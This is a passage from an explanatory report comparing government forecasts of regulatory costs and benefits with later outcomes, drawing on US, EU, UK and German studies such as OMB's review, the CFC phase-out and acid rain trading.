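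The lead rule with the ratio of 11.2 shows how much this matters. OSHA's $224 million estimate was for engineering work to clean the air in plants. Firms spent $20 million and relied mostly on hygiene and protective gear for workers instead, and lead levels in the air stayed high for years. OMB concluded that the engineering work was not feasible, so it listed the cost of the rule as an underestimate, although the same rule is the largest overestimate in Simpson's sample. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examines this kind of problem for 13 EPA rules by looking for the factors that made later costs differ from forecasts.

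Finally, the measure of error must treat over- and underestimates alike. The logarithm of the forecast ratio does this, because the logarithms of 2 and 0.5 are equal in size and opposite in sign. Averaging the logarithms across rules gives the bias, expressed as the logarithm of the geometric mean ratio. Averaging their absolute values gives the typical size of a miss, because opposite errors then don't cancel. For the 18 rules in Simpson's sample, the typical miss is a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, considerably larger than the average bias of 1.27.

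## Studies that compare many rules at once

In the 2010s, Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, wanted to check whole classes of US environmental rules, such as every limit the EPA had set on toxic air pollutants under one section of the Clean Air Act. This would have been close to a sound test, but Morgenstern reports that data problems made it infeasible. The institute instead held two competitions, one for its own staff and one for outside scholars, and chose proposals partly for their originality and scientific merit. This selection method does not produce a representative sample of rules.

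Other pooled studies, which compare forecasts with outcomes for many rules, could also only use rules that had data. Harrington and colleagues published their survey twice, as a working paper on 25 rules in 1999 and as a journal article on 28 rules in 2000. OMB (2005) covered 47 rules. Simpson summarises two smaller European surveys, by MacLeod and colleagues (2006) on eight UK rules and by Oosterhuis and colleagues (2006) on five EU environmental laws. Most of these researchers called a forecast accurate if it came within 25 percent of the outcome.

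| Study | What it compares | Costs: too high / accurate / too low | Benefits: too high / accurate / too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues (1999) | 25 rules, 18 of them US federal | 12 / 5 / 2 | 9 / 10 / 4 |
| Harrington and colleagues (2000) | 28 rules | 14 / – / 3 | – |
| OMB | 47 US federal rules | 16 / 12 / 12 | 19 / 18 / 2 |
| Morgenstern | 34 comparisons, all American | 10 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 6 / 6 |
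| MacLeod and colleagues | 8 UK rules | 5 / 1 / 2 | – |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues | 5 EU laws | 4 / 1 / 0 | – |

The table omits rules without a usable later figure, so the counts in a row don't always add up to the sample size. For Harrington and colleagues, "benefits" means the physical effect of the rule, usually the pollution it removed.

Every study found that cost forecasts were too high more often than too low, and the three studies that checked benefit forecasts found the same pattern. A rule that cost less than forecast may therefore also have had smaller benefits than forecast. The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the samples overlap and partly for reasons visible only in the individual ratings.

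One small reason is that Morgenstern measures the 25 percent margin from the later figure, while Harrington and colleagues and OMB measure it from the forecast. Morgenstern's method therefore classifies slightly more forecasts as overestimates.

### Total cost, unit cost and quantity

The 1999 working paper gives two different counts of the rules whose total costs exceeded the forecast. The abstract and conclusion give six, but the table of results and the rule-by-rule appendix show two. Six rules had unit costs above the forecast, and the researchers could not determine total costs for another count of six, so the figure in the abstract is probably a mistake. The two rules whose total costs did exceed the forecast are both small, an EPA ban on the pesticide aldicarb and an OSHA rule on the powered platforms that hang from tall buildings.

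The number of forecasts rated too high rose from 12 in the working paper to 14 in the article, and the number rated too low rose from 2 to 3, probably because the article added three pesticide rules. Harrington and colleagues had left some minor pesticide rules out of the working paper because of their small economic impact, although later studies of them were in preparation. OMB's list cites the article for ratings of three pesticide rules that are not in the working paper. The forecasts were too high for nitrofen on broccoli and propargite on strawberries, and too low for CDEC on lettuce. Simpson's summary of the article describes 11 of its rules as accurate, but that number probably includes the six whose total cost nobody could determine.

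The results differ for unit costs, meaning the cost per unit of pollution removed. Forecasts were too high for 12 of the 25 rules, accurate for 7 and too low for 6. However, the 18 US federal rules in the appendix split evenly, with six in each group. The overall tendency to overestimate comes entirely from the seven rules that California or foreign governments issued. Forecasts were too high for six of these and accurate for one.

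Federal agencies did tend to overestimate the reductions their rules would achieve. The EPA overestimated the reduction in pollution from four of its ten rules and underestimated it for one. OSHA overestimated the reduction from five of its eight rules and underestimated it for none. For its 1972 asbestos rule, for example, OSHA overestimated how much asbestos workers were already breathing, so the rule removed less and cost less than expected.

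Harrington and colleagues also noted that compliance differed substantially from the agency's plan in four of the 12 cases where total cost was overestimated. In three of the four, the agency underestimated the unit cost. These rules were harder to obey than the agency thought, so firms obeyed only part of them or the agency made exceptions, and total spending fell below the forecast. Without the four cases, 8 forecasts of total cost were too high and 2 were too low.

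Forecasts of total cost may have improved over time, though forecasts of unit cost did not improve noticeably. Total cost forecasts were too high for all five federal rules from before 1981, when the White House began its formal review of agency analyses. Of the forecasts for later rules, five were too high, four were accurate and two were too low. But all five early rules came from OSHA and most of the later ones came from the EPA, so the apparent improvement may only reflect which agency made the forecasts.

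### Two verdicts on the same rules

OMB found 16 cost forecasts too high and 12 too low, a much more even split than the 12 and 2 in the 1999 working paper, although the two studies share many rules. Of the working paper's 12 overestimates, OMB rated only three as too high (cotton dust in textile mills, formaldehyde, and cleaner-burning petrol). It rated the forecasts for coke ovens, lead and the pesticide dinoseb as too low. It rated the CFC forecast as accurate because it used the later of two analyses. The other five rules are not on its list.

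Two of those five are OSHA's asbestos and vinyl chloride rules, which OMB excluded because the cost estimates came from industry. Two more are Californian markets in pollution permits, which OMB left out because it counted only federal rules. The fifth is the second phase of the national acid rain programme, which limits sulphur dioxide from power stations, and OMB included only the first.

The dinoseb ban shows how the same facts can lead to opposite ratings. In 1986 the EPA forecast that the ban would cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year through smaller harvests. It then allowed farmers in several southern states to use paraquat, a cheaper weedkiller, and they saved around $400,000 a year. Harrington and colleagues therefore recorded the forecast of total cost as too high, while OMB recorded it as too low. OMB argued that the EPA had granted the exemption because the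 ban was turning out worse than expected, and that nobody had estimated how much of the harvest farmers lost by switching to a less effective product.

Harrington and colleagues measured what people spent, and OMB judged what the rule would have cost if the agency had carried it out as planned. OMB's approach comes closer to testing the forecast, because the EPA's forecast assumed a complete ban. But it requires a judgement about something that never happened, whereas spending is at least partly observable.

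The cost forecast for the acid rain programme's second phase has been rated both too high and too low. In 1999 Harrington and colleagues rated it too high, relying on model estimates from before the phase began. Morgenstern's later survey includes a study by Chan and colleagues (2017) of what power stations actually did in 2002. They found that nearly a quarter of the generating units were not using the cheapest way to comply, which they attributed to state politics and institutions. Morgenstern lists the costs as underestimated because the forecast had assumed the cheapest solution throughout.

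### Benefits and benefit-cost ratios

OMB considered the benefit-cost ratio the most important test because errors in benefits and costs may cancel out. If the predicted ratio was too high, the rule delivered less benefit per dollar of cost than the agency had predicted. OMB found that 22 predicted ratios were too high, 11 were accurate and 14 were too low, and called this tendency to overestimate the most robust pattern in its data. The tendency remained when OMB excluded rules that lacked a later figure for either costs or benefits (15 too high, 8 accurate, 9 too low), and when it excluded the pesticide rules (16 too high, 9 accurate, 9 too low).

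OMB did not test what happens without OSHA. Sorting its 47 ratings by agency gives this:

| Agency | Rules | Ratio too high | Accurate | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA (workplace safety) | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| EPA (environment) | 18 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Energy Department | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

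OSHA's rules account for half of the ratios that were too high. For the other agencies' 34 rules, 11 ratios were too high and 14 too low. Excluding rules that lack half of the later evidence, the count for those agencies is 11 too high and 9 too low. OMB's finding therefore applies mostly to OSHA, whose benefit forecasts were poor. For three OSHA rules, on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation, the later study found no benefits.

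Even the evidence on OSHA is narrower than 13 rules suggests. Six of the ratings come from one study, Seong and Mendeloff (2004), which checked only benefits, and OMB assumed that the cost forecasts for these rules had been accurate. For the Energy Department's appliance standards, OMB had later figures on costs but not on benefits, and it assumed that the benefit forecasts had been accurate. All four of the department's ratios that count as too low depend on that assumption.

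The road-safety agency had the best record, according to OMB, and was the only one to underestimate any benefits. It still overestimated the benefits of the extra brake light in the rear window of cars by a factor of eight and underestimated the cost by a factor of two, so its forecast benefit-cost ratio was 16 times too high. OMB nevertheless considered the light very cost-effective, and it reached the same conclusion about air bags, whose life-saving effect the agency had overstated by a factor of three or more. A much better forecast would not have changed the decision in cases like these.

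This argument works only for rules with a wide margin. An accurate benefit-cost ratio can also hide a large error in net benefits. When the agency changed its standard for car bumpers in 1982, it expected cars to become cheaper to build but to suffer more damage in collisions. It overestimated both effects by about a factor of two, so the ratio was right and OMB marked it as accurate, but the net benefit per car was $8 instead of the predicted $15.

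Harrington (2006), in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*, found OMB's comparison problematic and only slightly better than a report by Mark Crain for the Small Business Administration. Crain's report put the cost of federal regulation at $1 trillion, while OMB's partial estimate was $34 billion to $39 billion a year. Harrington and OMB differ most on the ratio of benefits to costs. The survey by Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of cost per unit of benefit were too high about as often as too low, whereas OMB found that agencies usually overestimated benefits relative to costs.

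OMB attributed the gap to the rules it had excluded. In nine of the article's 28 cases, the forecast did not come from a US federal agency, and seven of those nine rules had higher benefits relative to costs than forecast. This fits the pattern in unit costs, where the overestimates not offset by underestimates came from California and abroad. OMB's explanation accounts for why the article's count was more favourable to regulators, but OMB's own count depends too heavily on OSHA to be representative of federal agencies.

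### How large the errors were

Counts don't distinguish small errors from large ones. OMB gives the size of the error for some of its rules, and the large errors in cost forecasts are all overestimates. Six forecasts were at least five times the later cost. They were for cotton dust in textile mills, two standards for room air conditioners and three pesticide restrictions. The most extreme was the forecast for restricting propargite on strawberries, at 24 times the later cost. The largest underestimate of known size was for the extra brake light, which cost twice the forecast.

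Skewed costs of the kind Simpson described should produce the opposite, with the biggest surprises among rules that cost many times the forecast.

Very expensive outcomes may be missing from the figures, probably in part because governments back down before firms pay such costs. This would make the average cost forecast look more inflated than it was. OMB notes that officials can let farmers use an otherwise prohibited substitute if a pesticide ban proves much more expensive than expected. OSHA could not enforce its coke oven and lead limits through engineering work even a decade after issuing them, so nobody knows what full compliance would have cost. OMB does not say how large either underestimate was. The 24-fold overestimate also matters less than it seems, since the pesticide rules involved relatively small sums.

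### How many separate findings there are

Morgenstern's survey suggests that ten cost forecasts were too high and two were too low, but the ten come from only three case studies and the two from two others. A study of energy standards for household appliances accounts for five of the overestimates, for room air conditioners, refrigerators, dishwashers, clothes washers and clothes dryers. A study of federally funded loans for sewage treatment accounts for four, one for each state it covered. The third study, on protected habitat for endangered species, accounts for one. The two underestimates come from studies of acid rain and renewable fuel.

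Some of these ratings are also open to doubt. Taylor and colleagues (2015), who studied the appliances, compared actual prices with the forecasts and credited the standards with any improvement beyond what the Energy Department had predicted, without separating out technical progress that might have happened anyway. Their quality measures also missed some problems, such as the mould damage for which owners of front-loading washers later won compensation in a class-action settlement. The sewage study's cost figures rely on what towns asked to borrow, and Morgenstern notes that towns may have had strategic reasons for the size of their requests.

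The renewable fuel rule, which requires biofuel in the US fuel supply and lets companies trade credits, suggests that regulators do not always overestimate costs. Lade and colleagues (2015) used the credit prices as an upper limit on what the rule added to wholesale fuel prices. The credit prices exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013 and again in 2014, then fell when the agency announced lower requirements. The EPA had not allowed for delays in building an advanced biofuel industry or for uncertainty in fuel prices.

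Regulators in the survey overestimated benefits more often than Morgenstern's phrase "a slight tendency" suggests. Five of the six underestimates come from the appliance study. Without that study, ten forecasts were too high, six were accurate and one was too low.

Nine of the ten overestimates come from studies with a comparison group, meaning similar plants, products or cases that the rule did not cover. Such studies give better evidence than before-and-after comparisons because the comparison group shows roughly what would have happened without the rule. For example, Gray and Shadbegian (2015) compared pulp and paper mills under an EPA rule with mills the rule did not cover. The rule cut chloroform by almost exactly as much as the EPA had forecast, but it cut other volatile chemicals by only about half the forecast amount, and there was no significant reduction in fine particles.

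Lutter (2015) studied a rule requiring egg farmers to control a strain of salmonella that occurs almost only in eggs. He compared illness from that strain with illness from other strains common in poultry but not in eggs, and could not rule out that the rule had no effect.

Morgenstern himself thought there were too few cases, and their methods varied too much, to allow any statistical inference. He recommended choosing future cases at random from all major rules.

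### Outside the United States

The evidence is mostly American, and mostly about pollution and safety. All of OMB's and Morgenstern's rules are from the United States, and so are 22 of the 25 in the 1999 working paper. The other three are from Singapore, Norway and Ontario. Singapore expected its charge for driving into the city centre to cut morning traffic by 25 to 30 percent, and traffic fell by between a third and a half, although congestion grew elsewhere in the city. Planners in Bergen, Norway, expected a toll ring to reduce traffic by 3 percent, and it fell by 6 to 7 percent. Officials in both cities underestimated the direct effect of a price on drivers, unlike the forecasters of most of the American rules. In Ontario, the forecast for a set of water pollution rules was accurate in total but far off for the nine individual industries.

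The UK and EU surveys agree with the American ones on costs, though they cover only 13 rules in total. In four of the five EU cases, the forecast was at least twice the later cost. Forecasts for the Dutch environmental plan in Simpson's sample were much more accurate. They were too high for five of eight regulations, but only one was at least twice the later cost. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this to the country's relatively good statistics.

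Much less is known about rules on working conditions. Fooks and Mills (2017) examined these rules in *The Tolerable Cost of European Union Regulation*. They searched an academic database and the web for studies that compared forecasts in impact assessments with independent later evaluations. After excluding studies that were published before 2000, were not in English or repeated earlier results, they had 14 studies.

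One study tested the Vote Leave campaign's claim, made during the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, that EU rules cost the UK economy £33.3 billion a year. The think tank Open Europe had calculated this figure by adding up cost estimates from the British government's impact assessments of the 100 most burdensome EU-derived rules. Any consistent bias in those estimates would also bias the total.

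Fooks and Mills concluded that such totals are a poor guide to what social regulation costs or achieves. They also read 11 of the underlying assessments, all on employment or workplace safety. Ten contained assumptions that mattered for the cost figure but lacked solid evidence. Eight relied to some degree on estimates from business, and the researchers found any sign that officials had verified those estimates in only one of the eight. Four put no monetary value on any benefit.

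Unverified business figures would tend to raise the £33.3 billion forecast, in line with the pooled studies. But those studies mostly measured the cost of filters, pesticides and appliances in the United States, so they cannot show how much to reduce a forecast for British employment law.

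## Case studies of environmental and chemical rules

To explain why a forecast was wrong, researchers have to study a single rule and find out who made the forecast, what data they used, and what firms then did and paid. Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues (2006), in *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation*, did this for six areas of environmental law at the European Commission's request. Five of these are the EU laws in the pooled table. The sixth, packaging waste, has no ratio because nobody had studied its costs in comparable depth beforehand.

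| Rule | Who made the forecast | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Large combustion plants, UK | State electricity company | 6–10 |
| Large combustion plants, Germany | Power industry | 2 |
| Large combustion plants, Netherlands | Environment ministry | 1.5–2 |
| Industrial pollution, Flemish ceramics industry | Equipment suppliers | About 1.1 (investment), over 1.2 (running costs) |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Chemical industry | 2.5 |
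| Vehicle and fuel standards, Netherlands | National environmental plan | 2 |
| Nitrates from farming, Denmark | National studies | 1.9 |
| Nitrates from farming, Netherlands | National studies | 1.2 |

On these figures, forecasts were about double the later cost or more in four of the five areas, all but the ceramics industry. That count is uncertain, however. For nitrates, for example, the overall ratio of "about 2" is the Danish ratio for the cost per kilogram of nitrogen kept out of the environment. Per hectare of farmland, the Danish forecast was 1.7 times the later cost (€103 against €62), and the Dutch forecast matched the later cost (€174). Dutch farmers spent what was forecast but cut more nitrogen than expected. The European Court of Justice also ruled that the Dutch system did not properly implement the directive, so Dutch costs are weak evidence of what the directive costs.

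### Power stations in three countries

The 1988 directive on large combustion plants limited emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust from big boilers, most of them in power stations. Forecasters in three countries estimated the cost of roughly the same requirement, and their estimates were wrong in different ways.

In 1979, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board estimated that sulphur controls would raise the cost of generating electricity by 25 to 30 percent. A later analysis put the increase at 2.5 to 5 percent. The forecast assumed that coal-fired stations would install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from waste gas. But after the government privatised the industry, generators switched to a new kind of gas-fired station that the 1988 European directive did not cover, so few coal stations needed scrubbers. The board's engineers may have been right about the price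 of a scrubber. Their estimate also came nine years before the directive, so it can hardly be called a forecast of the directive's cost.

German power companies had less freedom. An ordinance of 1983, very similar to the later directive, led them mostly to install scrubbers. The Federal Environment Agency had forecast an investment of €23 million for a small plant and €73 million for a large one. In a later survey of the industry, the figures were €29 million and €84 million, so the agency's forecasts were 13 to 21 percent too low. The industry's own forecast was roughly double the agency's and about 1.6 to 1.7 times the later cost. The German ratio of 2 in the table compares the two forecasts. The evidence for the industry's forecast is thin, only a quotation in an earlier study and the word of the official who had made the agency's estimate.

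That official explained why the agency's estimate was so close. Its staff had interviewed the firms that sold scrubbers, which had already prepared many bids and worked out the costs in detail. The power companies also installed the equipment within a few years, before prices had time to change much.

The Dutch comparison, which checks a ministry's forecast against the national statistics office's figures, has the best data. The ministry based its forecast in the late 1980s on the first small installations, and the technology then improved. The forecast was 1.5 times the actual cost in 1990 and about twice the actual cost in 2004. The cost of a catalytic converter for a petrol car in the Netherlands also fell, from €771 in 1985 to €285 in 2000. A forecast that ignores falling prices therefore looks worse the later an evaluator checks it, so evaluators who check the same forecast in different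 years can correctly report different ratios.

In 1999, analysts asked equipment suppliers what it would cost the Flemish ceramics industry to remove sulphur from kiln gases. The suppliers' estimates of investment costs were within 20 percent of what operators later reported. However, they overestimated both the running costs and how much sulphur the equipment would remove. These two errors roughly cancelled out, so the forecast cost per unit of sulphur removed was realistic.

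### British air quality policy

*An Evaluation of the Air Quality Strategy* (Watkiss, Baggot and colleagues, 2004) compared the British government's appraisals with what happened between 1990 and 2001. For road transport, officials had forecast costs of £16.1 billion to £22.8 billion, and the researchers put the actual cost at around £3 billion, so the forecasts were about five to eight times too high. For electricity, officials had forecast that two international agreements on sulphur would cost £5.4 billion to £29.7 billion. The actual cost was probably below £2 billion, so those forecasts were roughly 3 to 15 times too high.

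The transport figure is the less certain of the two, and the researchers call it indicative only. The concluding chapter of the same report, published as AEA Technology's *Evaluation of the Air Quality Strategy* after the consultancy that led the work, lists the policies one by one:

| Policy | Forecast (£ million) | Later figure (£ million) | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unleaded petrol | 2,590 | 1,036 | 2.5 |
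| First EU emission standard for petrol cars | 5,834–8,751 | 437–729 | 12–13 |
| Fuel standards for 2000 | 737 | 368 | 2.0 |
| Fuel standards for 2005, introduced early | 270 | 135 | 2.0 |
| Four other policies | 6,679–10,459 | Not known | – |

Policies with no later figure account for more than 40 percent of the forecast cost. The researchers estimated that all the policies together cost £2 billion to £4 billion, but the four with later figures account for £2.0 billion to £2.3 billion, so the lower end of the total leaves nothing for the others. Both later figures for fuel standards are half the forecast, which suggests that the researchers applied a rule of thumb and did not measure the cost separately.

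The overall result depends heavily on the first emission standard for petrol cars. Without it, the other three forecasts total 2.3 times the later cost. AEA Technology explains that forecasters often included the cost of specific components that manufacturers turned out not to need, and added up the costs of successive standards as if manufacturers had to start from scratch each time.

For electricity, the researchers attributed most of the gap to privatisation and the switch to gas. The electricity result therefore largely repeats the case of the British power stations and is not separate evidence. It also depends on how much of the switch an evaluator credits to environmental policy. The researchers estimated that air quality policy caused between 38 and 100 percent of the fall in sulphur dioxide, and that the first of the two agreements cost between nothing and £4.8 billion. At the top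 of that range, the lowest forecast (£4.6 billion) was about right.

They also found that officials had underestimated some costs. Estimates of the price of scrubbers rose over successive appraisals of a later EU directive on national emission ceilings. Another directive, which set limits for air quality, cost much more than expected because the modellers had overlooked pollution hot-spots in cities. Their estimates of the cost of pollution controls were sound, but they had misjudged how much cleaning up the limits would require. The UK survey by MacLeod and colleagues had similarly mixed results.

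### The ozone case, step by step

Researchers have examined the phase-out of CFCs more closely than any other case, and some forecasts were too high and others too low. The economist James Hammitt tested the American forecasts in a 2000 paper. *Literature review on ex-post assessment of costs to business of environmental policies* (2005), from the Amsterdam research institute IVM, summarises his work.

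The earliest forecast dates from May 1986, before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs. In a study for the research organisation RAND, industry experts under contract to the EPA estimated how much CFC use would fall at each price, assuming users could switch only to existing technology. The EPA made its own forecasts in 1987 and 1988 with models that allowed for new technology. Its 1988 cost estimates were three times its 1987 estimates.

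Hammitt then used the market price of CFCs to measure the outcome, because nobody could add up what thousands of firms had spent on avoiding them. The limits made CFCs scarce and so more expensive. A firm keeps buying them as long as that is cheaper than switching, so the rise in price roughly equals the marginal cost, which is the cost of avoiding the last kilogram that the limits rule out.

Hammitt also needed a baseline, an estimate of CFC use without the treaty, to work out how large a cut the price rise had achieved. Suppose a hypothetical country used 100 units of CFCs in 1986 and 60 a few years later. If use would have stayed at 100 without the treaty, the cut is 40 percent. If it would have grown to 120, the cut is 50 percent. Suppose also that forecasters had expected a 40 percent cut to raise the price by $2 a kilogram and a 50 percent cut to raise it by $4, and that the price rose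 by $3. The forecast was then a third too low under the first baseline and a third too high under the second. Hammitt used three baselines so that his verdict would not depend on a single guess.

He found that the May 1986 forecast had been substantially too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and slightly too low for CFC-113. The August 1988 forecast appears to have been too low. The EPA had assumed more innovation in that forecast and seems to have gone too far, which suggests that correcting forecasts this way can introduce the opposite error. The evidence that this forecast was too low is weaker, however. OMB rated it as accurate, and IVM's summary is inconsistent, since it also describes the EPA's estimates as far too high for the first years and accurate for the middle ones.

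Oosterhuis and colleagues collected other figures from the same phase-out, with ratios of predicted to actual cost from 1.25 to 125. The larger ratios reflect changes to the rule more than forecasting skill. For the ratio of 125, users were expected to spend $300 million on records and reports, but firms spent $2.4 million because regulators decided to collect the records from the few producers and importers of CFCs instead of from everyone who used them. A ratio of 40, for a foam plant, arose because regulators temporarily let such plants use a less harmful substitute.

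The ratio of 2.5 is for a CFC substitute that industry expected to cost ten times as much as CFCs, but which cost three to five times as much. The smallest ratio, 1.25, understates the forecasting error because the researchers divided the predicted price level by the actual one. The forecast was that consumer product prices would rise by 20 to 25 percent, but they hardly rose.

Reports differ on how far the EPA's estimate of the cost of cutting CFC use fell. In 1988 the EPA expected that halving CFC use would cost $2.7 billion. By 1992 it expected a complete phase-out to cost $3.8 billion, according to a table in *Overestimating the Costs of Compliance with Environmental Regulation* (Arros and Brownlee, 2015), a paper for the Canadian think tank Sustainable Prosperity. That is about 30 percent less per unit avoided. Oosterhuis and colleagues give $1.9 billion for the complete phase-out, but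 this is half of $3.8 billion and so probably the cost of half the phase-out. Both reports compare forecasts, so they show that the EPA became more optimistic but not whether it was right.

### Sulphur dioxide trading

Since 1995, power companies in the American acid rain programme have received permits that they can sell or save for later years. According to IVM's summary, the economist Denny Ellerman compared several rounds of cost forecasts in a 2003 evaluation. Early proposals to control acid rain were expected to cost $3.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. Forecasts for the programme that Congress enacted were $2.3 billion to $6.0 billion. By 2003, analysts expected it to cost $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion in 2010.

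The first drop, from the early proposals to the law, reflects a change in the rules rather than a forecasting error. The early proposals were more expensive because they would have forced many plants to install scrubbers and allowed little trading. Only the second drop measures accuracy, and it implies that the forecast was too high by a factor of between 1.6 and 6. The figure for 2010 was still a projection, although analysts based it on what power companies had spent so far. Two studies' estimates of that spending for 1995, $726 million and $832 million, differ by about 15 percent.

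The overestimates look larger when measured by allowance prices. Industry had expected an allowance for one ton of sulphur dioxide to cost about $1,500 and the EPA had expected $750, but allowances sold for $100 to $170 in 1995. Prices were low partly because low-sulphur coal had become cheap and easy to get, which had little to do with the rule, and partly because the law gave power companies 3.5 million bonus allowances. The price reflects the cost of cutting one more ton in a particular year, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the whole programme.

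### Industry's forecasts and regulators' forecasts

In a few cases, industry and a regulator forecast the cost of the same rule, which allows a direct comparison:

| Rule | Industry's forecast | Regulator's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers in German power stations | About twice the regulator's | €23–73 million per plant | €29–84 million per plant |
| US sulphur dioxide allowances | $1,500 per ton | $750 per ton | $100–170 per ton |
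| US vehicle emission rules | Nearly $500 per car too high | About $100 per car too high | Observed price rise |

The last row comes from a study by Anderson and Sherwood (2002), which IVM also summarises. They also looked at American fuel rules, for which industry's forecasts were about two to six times the actual rise in prices. Almost all the EPA's fuel forecasts were also too high, but by less. Prices are an imperfect measure of cost, because a carmaker or refinery may absorb part of the cost for a while. This would make both sets of forecasts look worse than they were, but industry's would still be higher than the EPA's.

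In all these cases industry's forecast was higher than the regulator's, and in all but the German case the regulator's was also too high. A survey that mixes the two will therefore exaggerate regulators' errors. But the two sources are not independent, because regulators often get their cost data from the firms they regulate. The 1986 CFC forecast, which counts as the EPA's, came from industry experts.

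Researchers disagree about whether firms exaggerate costs on purpose. Watkiss and colleagues found no evidence that they do, and thought that firms instead made pessimistic assumptions and left out the savings from learning and mass production. Oosterhuis and colleagues found little evidence that firms knowingly supplied biased figures, but their account of the German case suggests that power companies hoped high estimates would stop the ordinance. Ecologic, a research institute that worked on the same project, notes that firms have a reason to forecast high costs, because doing so may prevent a rule or win them exemptions.

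Caution can produce high cost forecasts without any intent to mislead. In 2002 the consultancy Ecotec interviewed senior executives of oil companies in Britain about an EU directive on fuel quality. They said their first estimates were on the high side because setting aside too little money for a project was too risky. They expected engineers to improve the designs but did not count on savings from those improvements. Some refineries also met the new limits at first by importing low-sulphur fuel and blending it, which required little investment.

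The clearest sign that companies present costs strategically comes from a study by James Coleman, which Arros and Brownlee describe. Coleman found that oil companies stressed the cost and danger of the American renewable fuel rule to regulators but presented it to investors as an ordinary cost of doing business. Caution does not easily explain this difference. But the EPA badly underestimated the cost of the rule in 2013 and 2014, so a self-interested warning can still be closer to the truth than the official forecast.

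Regulators also make mistakes that have nothing to do with industry. When Arizona introduced stricter emission tests for cars, the EPA underestimated the total cost by 15 percent, mainly because it expected drivers to save more fuel than they did. Some of its errors partly offset each other. Repairs cost more than the agency had assumed, but fewer cars failed the test, and the agency had valued drivers' waiting time at $20 an hour, while the evaluators used $8.62.

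### How far the cases generalise

Case studies are useful for finding the cause of an error. The ratio of 6 to 10 for British power stations would look like incompetence or deceit without the details of the case, which show that it was mostly the result of a change in energy policy. Case studies are much less useful for showing how common an error is, partly because researchers can only reconstruct a forecast where good records exist. Three of the five EU areas with a ratio include Dutch data, and Oosterhuis and colleagues believed that only the Netherlands had the statistics needed to check the costs of vehicle standards.

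As in the pooled surveys, the same few rules recur, with CFCs, acid rain and the British power stations each appearing in several of these reports. Arros and Brownlee reproduce a list of 12 American rules. For all but one, the first estimate was at least double the later one, but some of the later figures are only revised forecasts. The list includes OSHA's rule on coke ovens, with a forecast of $200 million to $1 billion and a later cost of $160 million, although OMB rated the forecast for that rule as too low.

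Underestimates of cost may be more common among rules that attract less attention. IVM found only a few in the studies it reviewed, including one on reducing dioxin emissions in New Zealand, but it noted anecdotal evidence that governments tend to underestimate the cost of public projects such as waste-water plants. Most of the cases above are rules for private industry, where firms keep the savings if they find a cheaper way to comply.

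Predictions about chemical rules are especially hard to check. Dudley's OECD paper *Retrospective evaluation of chemical regulations* (2017) treats every forecast as a hypothesis about what a rule will do, which a later evaluation can test. Evaluators face the usual obstacles of an uncertain baseline, benefits that are hard to measure and weak incentives to check. Dudley notes that evaluators of publicly funded programmes have a long tradition of checking results, while regulators have given the task little attention and even less money, despite government guidelines that require it.

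People used case studies of earlier rules to question the cost estimates for REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, before it took effect. REACH requires companies to register the substances they make or import and to supply safety data. While the EU was negotiating the law, industry warned of very high costs. At a meeting in Scheveningen, reported by the news site edie, one speaker suggested that the estimates were probably too high because they relied on companies' predictions. The Dutch economics minister, Karien van Gennip, still thought the burden on business was too high. In 2004 the International Chemical Secretariat, a Swedish organisation, argued that industry had raised false alarms before, relying mainly on three earlier collections of cases, including the survey by Harrington and colleagues.

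Those cases are a reason to distrust industry's cost estimates, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much to subtract. Most of the large overestimates concerned equipment or materials that firms replaced with something cheaper, as when they switched from coal to gas or from CFCs to new coolants. A company that has to register a substance cannot avoid the paperwork by innovating, although it can share the work with other companies or stop selling the substance. The cost of registration depends heavily on how many substances and firms the law covers, and the cases provide little evidence of how well regulators forecast those numbers.

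## Official follow-up measurement in Germany and Austria

Every year, Germany's statisticians check ministries' forecasts for dozens of rules by measuring how many cases and hours each rule involves. Forecasts of this kind mattered for REACH. Austria also requires later checks of important forecasts, but the ministries that made the forecasts do the checking.

### How the German system works

The ministry drafting a rule first breaks it down into separate requirements, such as a duty to file a report. Officials then calculate the compliance cost of each requirement by multiplying the cost per case by the number of cases, according to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament. They do this separately for citizens, businesses and public authorities. They count only the change from existing law, as the Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) explains in *Bureaucracy costs Ex-ante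 estimation*.

All ministries have to follow Destatis' *Leitfaden zur Ermittlung und Darstellung des Erfüllungsaufwands in Regelungsvorhaben der Bundesregierung* (2022), an official guide with tables of standard times for common tasks and standard hourly wages. Under the guide, officials only have to give a realistic picture with reasonable effort, and scientific accuracy is unnecessary. Compliance cost in this sense leaves out taxes, social contributions, public fees, price rises and the returns a firm could have earned by investing its money elsewhere, so a rule can be expensive in ways that appear in neither the forecast nor the later check.

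Requirements likely to cost business less than €100,000 a year get a simplified calculation. In *Vereinfachtes Verfahren zur interaktiven Schätzung des Erfüllungsaufwands mittels maschinellen Lernens*, Levagin, Lange and colleagues (2022) describe how the Statistical Office trained a machine-learning model to make this calculation more accurate.

The National Regulatory Control Council (Nationaler Normenkontrollrat), an independent body set up by a 2006 law, then reviews the estimate. Since 2011 it has reviewed all compliance costs, not only those of paperwork. It checks whether a reader can follow the estimate and whether the ministry used the prescribed method. Between July 2011 and June 2025 it examined 5,358 drafts, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025 des Nationalen Normenkontrollrates* (2025). In each of the last two years of that period, it had less than five days for more than a fifth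 of the drafts, and it calls the shortest deadlines unacceptable. A reviewer with a few days can spot a missing requirement or a faulty calculation, but can hardly find out how many firms a rule will cover.

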